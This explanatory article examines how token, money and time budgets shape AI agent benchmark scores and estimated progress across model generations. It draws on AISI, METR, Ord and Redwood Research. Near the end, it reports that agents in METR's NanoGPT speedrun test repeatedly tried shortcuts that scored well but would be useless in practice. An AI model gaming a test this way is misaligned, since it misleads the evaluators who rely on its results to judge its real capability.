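Context compaction could bias a comparison for or against a model. McFadyen and colleagues start compaction at the same point for every model, so a model with a larger context window loses its full record earlier than it needs to. But each model writes its own summaries, so a model that summarises well has an advantage in long runs that it wouldn't have in short ones.

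McFadyen and colleagues chose their limit on reasoning tokens per model call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. A limit that suits one benchmark and the models tested on it may be too low for a newer model or a different kind of task. A larger total budget can't fully compensate, because it allows more calls but not longer reasoning within each call.

### When more reasoning lowers the score

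Raising a token cap can't lower a score that counts success at any point, but asking a model to reason more at each step can lower it, because that changes what the model does. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to provoke such drops. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable when the researchers varied its reasoning setting.

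They also let models choose how long to reason, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shorter responses with the longer ones. With five distracting statements in the question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its responses got longer. This second result is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model may also write more when it is already confused. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning didn't reduce accuracy. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment shows that such failures happen but doesn't measure how common they are in practical work.

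Later evidence from agents is mixed. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models and found no improvement from the higher setting in 21 of 36 comparisons. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), high effort raised the share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version. Claude Sonnet 5 also completed more tasks at high effort. The two papers use different tasks as well as different models, so their results don't establish that newer models no longer have the problem.

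*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports an exception. High reasoning effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Kimi's score fell most on tasks where the agent should notice a problem nobody has assigned to it. On 28 such tasks, its pass rate fell from 52% of runs at the default setting to 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it spent more effort on the assigned job and looked at less of the shared workspace where the problem was.

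*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents at higher effort often solve more tasks in total but fail some that they solved at lower effort. Chance differences between runs could produce the same pattern, so an evaluator needs repeated runs at each setting to find out which tasks agents do worse on with more reasoning.

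## Why newer models might gain more from extra compute

Long tasks take agents more tokens than short ones, and newer models' lead over older ones is largest on long, hard tasks, at least in cybersecurity. Newer models would therefore gain more from a larger budget even if they used each token no better. Better recovery from mistakes, different training, and benchmark answers in the training data may also contribute, but the evidence for each is weaker.

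### Tokens and task length

AISI compared the time that tasks take skilled humans with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them. It used 211 of METR's software tasks, with 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 capture-the-flag tasks of its own, with 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In both sets, the tokens roughly followed a power law,

$$T = c\,h^{b}$$

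where $T$ is the fewest tokens, $h$ is the human time, $c$ is a constant and the exponent $b$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes humans ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs about five times as many. Because the pattern holds even for the cheapest success on each task, AISI argues that it reflects the work a task requires and not just wasteful agents.

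The data leave out tasks that no agent solved. A long task that every agent failed to finish within its cap would probably have needed many tokens, so omitting it makes the line flatter than it should be. Using only the successful run with the fewest tokens makes the line steeper, because agents solve short tasks many more times. The lowest token count among a hundred successes on a short task is likely to be unusually low, while the lower of two on a long task may be close to typical. AISI also cautions that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

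The same post gives rough token counts that rise much faster with task length than the fitted law predicts. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week of work at billions. If a one-minute task takes 9,000 tokens, an exponent of 1 puts a 40-hour week, which is 2,400 times as long, at about 22 million. Going from thousands to billions would take an exponent of about 1.8. AISI doesn't explain the difference and says the full analysis is forthcoming. The rough figures may refer to typical runs instead of the cheapest ones. The figure for a week is also an extrapolation for cyber work, where AISI's longest reported task takes 12 hours.

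Other studies support a link between human time and agents' effort but differ on its strength. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how hard a question models can answer without writing out their reasoning. It expresses this difficulty both in human time (the time horizon) and in the number of reasoning tokens a reasoning model uses on such questions. Across frontier models, a time horizon ten times as long corresponds to about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent of nearly 1.2. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary computer use, agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 21% of the tasks that were easiest for humans and on none of the hardest.

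The link is much weaker for predicting how many tokens a single task will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with agents' token use on 500 software tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.32. About 11% of the tasks rated at more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at less than 15 minutes. Most of the 500 tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, which tends to lower the correlation, whereas AISI's data run from very short tasks to long ones.

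Something besides tokens must also limit agents on long tasks. Raising the cap 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, should be enough for tasks 20 to 70 times as long under the power law, but AISI's estimated time horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. Agents often fail long tasks even when they have enough tokens, and how often they fail may differ between generations.

### The half-life model

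Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple account of those failures in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

where $H$ is the agent's half-life, the same quantity as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's rationale is that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole.

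The model fits METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

In this model, fewer fatal errors can change the benefit of a larger budget. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take a human 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and both AI models use 1 million tokens per hour of human work. The older AI model has a half-life of 2 hours and the newer one 16 hours.

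| Task length | Tokens needed | Older model's success | Newer model's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1M | 71% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 2M | 50% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 4M | 25% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 8M | 6% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 16M | 0.4% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 32M | almost 0% | 25% |

A budget of 2 million tokens is enough to finish only the first two kinds of task, and on the whole benchmark the older model scores about 20% and the newer one 31%. A budget of 32 million tokens is enough to finish every task, and the scores rise to about 25% and 70%. The gap grows from 11 points to 44, even though both models use the same number of tokens for the same work.

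The larger budget helps the older model very little because the extra tokens are mainly useful for tasks on which that model has usually made a fatal error long before the end. The older model's success rate barely rises after 4 million tokens, while the newer model's keeps climbing. The newer model also gains more when gains are measured in odds rather than percentage points. The larger budget multiplies its odds of success by about 5, compared with about 1.3 for the older model.

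The example also reproduces a pattern seen when a token budget is split across several runs. If ten runs share the 32 million tokens, each run has 3.2 million, enough only for the one- and two-hour tasks. Both models then solve nearly all of those and score about 33%, up from 25% for the older model and down from 70% for the newer one. McFadyen and colleagues found changes in the same directions on FrontierMath, where ten short runs raised the average score but lowered the scores of three newer models.

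Unlike in this model, real agents vary in how many tokens they need, and newer ones often need fewer. They can also start again, and they sometimes notice and repair mistakes. Suppose each model learns after each attempt whether it succeeded and, if it failed, restarts from scratch until its tokens run out. With 2 million tokens, the older model then scores about 24% and the newer one about 32%. With 32 million, they score about 52% and 83%. Retries help the older model more, because it has more failures to fix, but the gap still widens from 8 points to 31.

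### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

A constant failure rate is only the simplest assumption. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, $\kappa$. With a half-life of $H$, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ becomes $2^{-(t/H)^{\kappa}}$. A $\kappa$ of 1 gives Ord's model, and a lower value means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower failure rate overall, but $\kappa$ showed no clear trend.

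Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. On this reading, newer models make fewer fatal errors at every stage of a task, but have not become more like humans, who rarely fail once well into one. But the data are thin, and the Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven others.

The failure rate may also only appear to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of a benchmark's tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each task. Its average success is 73% on one-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 73% at one hour would give only 8% at eight, so the average curve suggests a falling rate even though the rate is constant on every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026)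 proved a stronger result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Under the models he considers, a horizon curve of METR's or Hamilton's form can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precise the measurements.

Repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate is constant or rises during a task. If it is constant, the chance that two runs at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run at a two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. If it rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the long run should succeed less often than the pair of short runs.

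Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no significant sign of a falling rate in any of his main analyses. In the earlier release, comparisons between runs launched at different times pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the later release, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually timed.

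The test assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. If long tasks are also harder per hour, an agent may do worse on them without becoming more error-prone as it works. Zhao concludes that METR's data fit both explanations and that distinguishing them would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating instead of modeling the task as a chain of steps. An agent attempting a task is then like one chess player facing another. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of $H$ succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability $H/(H+t)$.

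The next table repeats the worked example under each assumption, with the same horizons and token costs.

| Assumption | Older, 2M tokens | Newer, 2M | Older, 32M | Newer, 32M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 20% | 31% | 25% | 70% |
| Falling failure rate ($\kappa$ = 0.6) | 19% | 28% | 30% | 65% |
| Length as a difficulty rating | 19% | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| Constant failure rate, with retries | 24% | 32% | 52% | 83% |

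The gap widens in every row because the newer model has a longer horizon and longer tasks use more tokens. This would happen whatever the reason for the longer horizon, so a widening gap in real data is not evidence that fatal errors in particular have become rarer.

### Recovery from mistakes

Newer agents may also be better at keeping track of their work and fixing errors, which would let them make use of tokens that an older agent would waste. The most direct evidence is a review by Kwa and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's o1 repeated failed actions much less often than an earlier GPT-4 model. They also saw better tool use and logical reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better error recovery. Both models are much older than the ones in AISI's study, and Kwa and colleagues still saw agents struggle when feedback was unclear or when the agents had to search for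 relevant information.

AISI observes that extra compute seems to help most in code, cyber and mathematics, where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that benchmarks differ mainly in how much they allow models to search, revise, use tools and check their own work. This explains why a large budget adds so little on HealthBench, but it explains the difference between generations only if newer models also use those opportunities better, which neither AISI analysis measured directly.

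Hamilton's results don't support the idea that recovery has improved, since $\kappa$ did not fall in newer models. But if Zhao is right, we can infer little from $\kappa$ about what happens within a task, so the lack of a trend isn't good evidence against better recovery either. One could test the idea by inserting the same mistake into runs by an older and a newer model and comparing how often each model repairs it. Zhao proposes this kind of experiment, combined with repeated runs on progressively longer parts of the same task.

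### Training and model size

Newer models may gain more from extra compute because developers trained them on longer tasks, which taught them to keep working productively. McFadyen and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in many ways, so their results can't show whether this training is the cause.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) remarks in its appendix that, on a METR chart of time horizon against tokens, o1 did better at small token budgets than o3 or GPT-5. The two later models had received more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). They reach longer horizons when they have more tokens, so the curves cross, and changing the chart's scale cannot remove the crossing. One would expect this pattern if training had taught the later models to work at greater length.

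However, Ord points out that some models on METR's charts don't answer until the last moment, which makes their scores at small budgets too low. More reinforcement learning also doesn't necessarily mean training on longer tasks. The crossing doesn't match AISI's benchmarks either, where newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets.

Model size may matter too. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose about five times as much per additional token as the smaller model's, but on tau2-bench, a test of agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks.

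Because the two models came out together, the difference can't be due to release date. But each slope is based on only three reasoning settings, and the smaller model may gain more on an easier benchmark because it has more room to improve. Size doesn't seem to change the general shape of the curve. Liu and colleagues tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, and all showed gains that shrank at large budgets.

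Ruiloba Portilla also grouped models by the half-year of their release. Newer groups scored higher at a given number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they kept improving up to a larger number of tokens. The gain per token before that point showed no consistent trend, so the newer groups look more like late flatteners than steep models. However, the data combine results from different models and settings, and the curves follow the ten best scores at each token level. They therefore don't show how any single model responds to a larger budget.

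### Overlap with training data

The training data for newer models may also include public benchmark problems, as McFadyen and colleagues warn for FrontierMath. This could raise their scores, but its effect on the slope is less clear. A model that has memorized an answer can usually give it early, which raises success at small budgets and leaves less room for improvement at large ones. A partly memorized method might have the opposite effect, by allowing a long attempt that would have failed to succeed near the cap.

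Two results are evidence against overlap between training data and test problems as the main explanation. Release date predicts slope most strongly on AISI's capture-the-flag suite, whose tasks are largely private. It hardly predicts slope on Humanity's Last Exam or SWE-Bench Pro, even though both are public and newer models had at least as much chance to learn their problems. On FrontierMath, overlap on one or two problems could still change the result. Testing the models on new problems of similar difficulty, written after every model's training data ended, would settle the question.

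### Whether the progress comes from higher spending

If newer models do better at large budgets, some of their progress may depend on spending more. Ord examined this with a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the cost of running it. He defined hourly cost as the cost of a model's attempt at a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the time the task takes a human. If a task takes a human two hours and the model's attempt costs $20, the hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes.

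He read off each curve's "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and its saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At the saturation point, a 10% higher cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR runs models well past the point where they stop improving.

| | Hourly cost | Share of the human cost |
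|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | 100% |
| Grok 4 at its sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 where its plateau begins | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 on 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 at its sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 on 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 292% |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable growth in spending. He cautions that the chart covers few models, that the prices for OpenAI's models seem to be estimates that may be several times too high, and that he did not plot hourly cost against release date.

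The missing plot matters most, because a correlation between horizon and cost doesn't show that costs rise over time. Ord's figures include a counterexample. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and reached a longer horizon at about a third of the hourly cost, with a two-hour task costing about $240, compared with about $525 for a 1.5-hour task on o3. Ord distrusts these prices, so the comparison is only suggestive.

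In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes his conclusion. It argues that a model can cost more to run either because it is doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or because it costs more relative to a human doing the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

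Suppose an older model completes one-hour tasks for $10 each, when a human would cost $100. If its successor completes eight-hour tasks for $80, spending per task has risen eightfold but is still 10% of the human cost, which is now $800. Redwood Research would not attribute that progress to higher spending. If the successor instead needs $400, the share has risen from 10% to 50%, and progress that depends on raising that share can't continue for long.

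The post's author expects each model's horizon to grow in proportion to cost at first and then level off. A more capable model would cost slightly less for the same task and level off later. The author suspects that most progress in 2025 took this form, with exceptions such as gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's curves use invented data, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

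Ord and Redwood Research disagree less than they appear to. Ord's hourly cost already accounts for task size, since dividing it by the human rate of $120 an hour gives the model's cost as a share of the human cost. Distinguishing larger tasks from higher relative spending therefore doesn't refute him. If hourly costs at a fixed point of comparison are rising, relative spending is rising too.

The criticism is stronger against Ord's choice of points. He compares each model at its own sweet spot or saturation point. A newer model that levels off later will saturate at a higher cost, even if it beats the older model at every lower cost. The hourly cost at saturation can therefore rise from one model to the next while a customer with a fixed limit on hourly cost gets steadily longer horizons.

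Both effects can occur in one model. GPT-5's cost rose about 24 times, from about $10 to $240, when tasks went from 45 minutes to two hours. A human's cost would have risen only in proportion to the time, so this part of GPT-5's horizon comes from higher relative spending. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) also draws agents' curves flattening sooner than humans' and considers this accurate for most tasks today.

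A fairer comparison would cap every model's spending at the same share of the human cost and measure how quickly horizons grow under that cap. At $13 an hour, about a ninth of the human rate, GPT-5 reaches 45 minutes. On Ord's figures, o3 can't reach a 50% success rate at that price on tasks of any length, because its lowest hourly cost is $40. So the horizon under the cap grew from o3 to GPT-5 with no rise in relative spending. Two models with doubtful prices aren't enough to establish a trend, but repeating the calculation for every model would address the dispute directly.

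Unlike a fixed token limit, such a cap grows with the task. A ninth of the human cost allows about $13 for an hour-long task and about $530 for a 40-hour one, so the cap doesn't cut off long tasks first. The worked example fits Redwood Research's description because both models use 1 million tokens per hour of human work at every task length. The newer model gains far more from a larger budget without costing more relative to a human.

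Prices also change after a model's release. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls by a median factor of 73 a year. This estimate is very uncertain, because a weighted average gives a factor of 27 or 32,000 depending on whether it includes one group of models. Even a factor of 27 would soon make a high hourly cost affordable. Ord accounts for falling costs. He expects practical use to lag behind the METR trend while costs come down, but he also expects the lag to grow.

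AISI's power law favours Redwood Research's side of the dispute. With an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0 and a constant price per token, the cheapest solution to a task ten times as long costs five to ten times as much, so its cost relative to the human cost stays the same or falls by up to half. But the rough figures in the same post favour Ord. Going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task would multiply the tokens by about 1,000 and the human time by 60, so the relative cost would rise about 17-fold.

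## How the budget changes measured progress between generations

AISI's estimate of how fast AI is improving at cyber tasks depends on how many tokens the models can use per task. For models released in the year to summer 2026, the trend in frontier time horizons is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Anyone measuring progress between generations must therefore first choose a budget and the unit to measure it in.

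### AISI's cyber trend at two budgets

AISI estimates the 80% time horizons of the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to them. In February 2026, it estimated that horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model moved the figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In November 2025, its estimate had been 8 months. AISI keeps the token budget in this series fixed, so larger budgets don't explain the acceleration. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

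If a horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, then after $m$ months

$$\log_2 h(m) = \log_2 h_0 + \frac{m}{D}$$

On a logarithmic axis this is a straight line that rises by $1/D$ doublings a month. Making the line 1.6 times as steep divides the doubling time by 1.6, so a doubling time of 4 months would become 2.5 months.

The 4.7-month and 60% figures can't be combined to show that horizons double every 2.9 months (4.7 / 1.6) at 50 million tokens, because AISI fitted them to models from different periods. The 4.7 months is based on models from late 2024 to February 2026, and the 60% on models from the year to summer 2026. If the later group includes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as seems likely, its doubling time at 2.5 million tokens is probably already shorter than 4.7 months.

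The trend gets steeper only if the larger budget multiplies newer models' horizons by more than older models'. If it multiplied every horizon by seven, the line would move up without changing slope. The next table compares the newest model, using the horizons AISI gives for the frontier, with an invented older model whose horizon at 2.5 million tokens is three doublings shorter.

| | 2.5M tokens | 50M tokens | Horizon multiplied by |
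|---|---|---|---|
| Model from a year earlier | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 |
| Newest model | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 |
| Doublings in the year | 3 | 4.8 | |

To make the trend 60% steeper, the larger budget has to help the newest model three or four times as much as the older one. AISI gives figures at both budgets for only one weaker model, and it doesn't fit this pattern. Its horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. It is 1.6 doublings behind the frontier at the small budget and 1.8 at the large one, so the line from this model to the frontier is only 14% steeper at the large budget. Unless the difference was larger before rounding, most of the 60% must come from other models.

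### How far to trust the 14-hour horizon

In May 2026, AISI couldn't calculate time horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap, but by summer it had published them at 50 million tokens. A change of statistical method probably made this possible. An ordinary logistic fit estimates the horizon that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. If an agent solves almost every task, including the longest, ever longer horizons fit about equally well, so the estimate has no upper limit. The summer analysis used a penalised fit, which keeps the estimate finite by penalising extreme values. But when the agent fails few long tasks, the estimate can depend heavily on the strength of the penalty.

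The suite also provides little basis for measuring long horizons. The 14-hour figure exceeds the length of its longest task, which is 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for the six tasks of 8 hours or more.

The frontier estimate sits at the end of the trend line, so an error in it changes the slope a lot. If the newest model's horizon at 50 million tokens were 10 hours, the trend in the example would be 44% steeper instead of 60%. If it were 28 hours, the trend would be 94% steeper. The difference would disappear only if the horizon were as short as 4 hours, so the direction of AISI's result is more certain than its size.

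Mythos Preview never failed any of the six longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so a small budget doesn't always lower measured ability. This result is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of roughly 2 hours at the same cap. A model that never fails at tasks of 8 hours or more should have a much longer horizon, unless it often fails at shorter ones or the penalty lowers the estimate. AISI doesn't name the model behind the 2-hour figure, so the figure may also describe a different model.

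### The case for a low cap

AISI keeps the low cap so that results stay comparable over time and models still fail some tasks. METR also gives the second reason in its July 2026 note on metrics of ability, saying that a smaller budget keeps scores distinct where a larger one would push them to the maximum.

Measurements under a low cap can give the correct growth rate even though they understate every horizon. If three successive models have horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours and the cap halves each of them, the measured horizons are 1, 2 and 4 hours, which still double with each model. The growth rate is correct only if the cap reduces every model's horizon by the same proportion. AISI's result at 50 million tokens is evidence that it doesn't, and that the low-cap series understates recent growth.

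What the low-cap series measures also changes over time. Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so they are the first to reach a fixed cap. If a model can already solve one of these tasks with a larger budget, its successor can improve the low-cap result only by using fewer tokens. The series then measures token efficiency as well as the difficulty of the work. That is useful to a customer who will pay for at most 2.5 million tokens, but it is a weaker guide to what the model could do with a larger budget.

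The choice of a 50-million-token cap also affects the measured trend. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on the suite were still improving at that cap, and AISI reports that the latest models score even higher with more than 100 million. A trend measured at 200 million tokens might be even steeper, or it might be flatter because the newest models had solved every task.

The number of runs that reach the token cap isn't enough to tell whether the cap is too low. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, compares two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With 2.5 million tokens, one model hit the limit on about 19% of the tasks it failed and the other on about 81%. A much larger budget barely raised the second model's success rate. It was still working when the tokens ran out, but it was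 not close to a solution. An evaluator can find this out only by letting some runs continue past the cap.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations under the same protocol over a wide range of budgets. A long-running series could do this by keeping its old budget cap for continuity and publishing a second trend at a larger cap. If the two trend lines rise in parallel, the cap affects only the level of the horizons. If the lines spread apart, the cap also affects the growth rate.

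### Caps that grow with the task

METR's data on software tasks seem to contradict AISI's result. There, a tight limit on spending barely slows progress. Since 2024, the 50% time horizon has doubled about every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending is unlimited or capped at one thirty-second of what a human would cost for the same task. (These costs are estimates from total token counts and list prices.)

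One result caps spending at a share of the human cost, which grows with the task, while the other caps tokens at a fixed number. The two caps can be compared in dollars. AISI paid an average of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. If the average run used its whole budget, a million tokens cost $0.20, so the 2.5-million-token cap is worth $0.50 on every task. The table uses Ord's assumed rate of $120 an hour for a software engineer.

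| Human time | Human cost | One thirty-second of it | Tokens this buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | $16 | $0.50 | 2.5M |
| 1 hour | $120 | $3.75 | 19M |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | $320 | $10 | 50M |
| 12 hours | $1,440 | $45 | 225M |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $150 | 750M |

The spending cap is only about 3% of the human cost, but it allows more tokens than AISI's low cap of 2.5 million on any task longer than 8 minutes, and more than AISI's larger budget of 50 million on any task longer than 2 hours 40 minutes. For a 40-hour task, it allows 300 times the low cap. The spending cap can therefore have almost no effect on the growth of horizons, while a fixed 2.5-million-token cap slows it.

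The true price per token is probably higher, because many runs end before using the whole budget. AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60. If a million tokens cost $1.20, the two crossover points in the table would move to 48 minutes and 16 hours. The fixed 2.5-million-token cap would still be far tighter on the long tasks that determine frontier horizons.

The kind of cap may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of results, since they also use different tasks, scaffolds and success thresholds. Setting the cap as a share of the human cost isn't always better, either. It suits the question of whether AI is cheaper than people, which Ord and Redwood Research disagree about. But the evaluator has to know how long each task takes a human, and very short tasks get small budgets. A one-minute task would get about 6 cents, or 300,000 tokens.

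### Tokens, money or time

Two models can have equal budgets in one unit and very different budgets in another. Tokens are the easiest unit to count, and token counts don't change when a company changes its prices. However, the amount of text in a token varies between models, because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer turns a file into 1,300 tokens and another turns it into 1,600, a model using the second tokenizer can read about 19% less text with the same budget. Larger models also generally do more computation per token.

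Some tokens are also cheaper than others. An agent rereads its record at every turn, and providers charge much less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap tools, therefore uses a weighted budget of 5 million tokens, in which an output token counts twice as much as an uncached input token and a cached input token counts a tenth as much. The example below compares two invented runs of 10 million tokens each, counting an uncached input token as one unit.

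| | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 9.0M | 0.9M | 0.1M | 2.0M |
| Run B | 6.0M | 3.0M | 1.0M | 5.6M |

The runs are equal by an ordinary count, but Run B is almost three times as large by the weighted count. Compared with the ordinary count, the weighted count makes a model's runs look larger if it writes long chains of reasoning and smaller if it mostly rereads its earlier work.

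A budget set in money accounts for differences in tokenizers, model size and the mix of tokens, and it shows what most customers want to know, which is how well a model performs for a given price. But prices include the provider's profit margin, and they change. If an older model's price has fallen by a factor of ten since its release, a $10 budget now buys ten times as many tokens, so the same model would score higher today than at launch. To compare it with a new model, the evaluator has to choose between launch prices, which show what customers could get at the time, and current prices, which show what the new model adds today.

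Elapsed time matters when someone is waiting for the result, but it also depends on the provider's hardware, how busy its servers are and how long the agent's commands take to run, none of which is a property of the model. The ratio of tokens to time also varies. On Terminal-Bench, the longest time limit is about 20 times the shortest, but McFadyen and colleagues estimate that it corresponds to only about eight times as many tokens, partly because many runs finish well before the longer limit.

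METR's note allows any of these units, but points out that comparing agents with humans requires a common one, such as dollars. It adds that the total should include every cost of the work, including the cost of experiments when an agent tries to speed up the training of another model.

No unit suits every purpose, so records are most useful when readers can convert them from one unit to another. If an evaluator publishes each run's duration and its cached, uncached and output token counts, anyone can recalculate the comparison when prices change.

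### METR's alternatives to a single score

METR's note describes each agent by a curve $s_A(x)$, its score after spending $x$, and humans by a similar curve $s_H(x)$. An agent's score at any reasonable budget is a good summary if its curve flattens early, but METR argues that the metric has to take spending into account if the curve keeps rising.

The choice of metric can decide which generation looks better. Suppose a human gains 1 point for every $1,000. An older agent scores 3 points with $100 and 4 with $1,000, and then stops improving. A newer one scores 2 points with $100, 5 with $1,000 and 8 with $10,000. Between the amounts given for each agent, its score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

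| Metric | Older agent | Newer agent | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $100 | 3 | 2 | older |
| Score with $10,000 | 4 | 8 | newer |
| Cost of scoring 3 | $100 | about $215 | older |
| Cost of scoring 6 | never scores 6 | about $2,150 | newer |
| Points gained from $1,000 to $10,000 | 0 | 3 | newer |
| Largest saving compared with a human | about $3,200 | about $4,000 | newer |
| Spending at which humans catch up | $4,000 | about $7,700 | newer |

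Another option is to report each agent's score at its plateau. Here the older agent's score would be 4, but the newer agent would have no score to report because it hasn't reached a plateau.

METR's time horizons follow the plateau rule, because Kwa and colleagues gave models enough tokens for their performance to stop improving. AISI's long-running cyber series uses a fixed budget. AISI notes that the doubling time in its series is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software results. Since the two series follow different budget rules, the similar doubling times don't establish that cyber and software abilities are advancing at the same pace.

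The last row of the table is what METR calls the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human with the same money:

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

The curves usually cross once, in which case the agent does better than a human on the same budget below the horizon and worse above it. The measure uses the whole curve, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick one budget in advance. It has no finite value if the agent outperforms humans at every budget, and it becomes unstable if the two curves are nearly parallel, because a small error then moves the crossing point a long way.

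METR (2026) tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become ...*, that figure comes from about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. The agents started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 per run, including experiment costs.

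GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from summer 2025, made no improvements that held up when METR checked their results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, from 2026, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 for all the human work on the project.

Only the newer models benefited from a large budget on this task. But this is a single task on which humans had already made 82 improvements, and the horizons depend directly on the uncertain estimate of human costs. If a 1% improvement actually costs $5,000 in labour, the horizon would double for an agent whose curve had already flattened. The results can't give a doubling time either, because no number of doublings leads from $0 to $3,300. METR did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 in these tests.

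Checking the results also takes a lot of work. The Decoder reports that the agents repeatedly tried shortcuts that produced good times in the test but would have been useless in practice. An evaluator who wants to plot a whole curve has to check the agent's work at many compute budgets, not just at the end.

### When the budget changes the ranking

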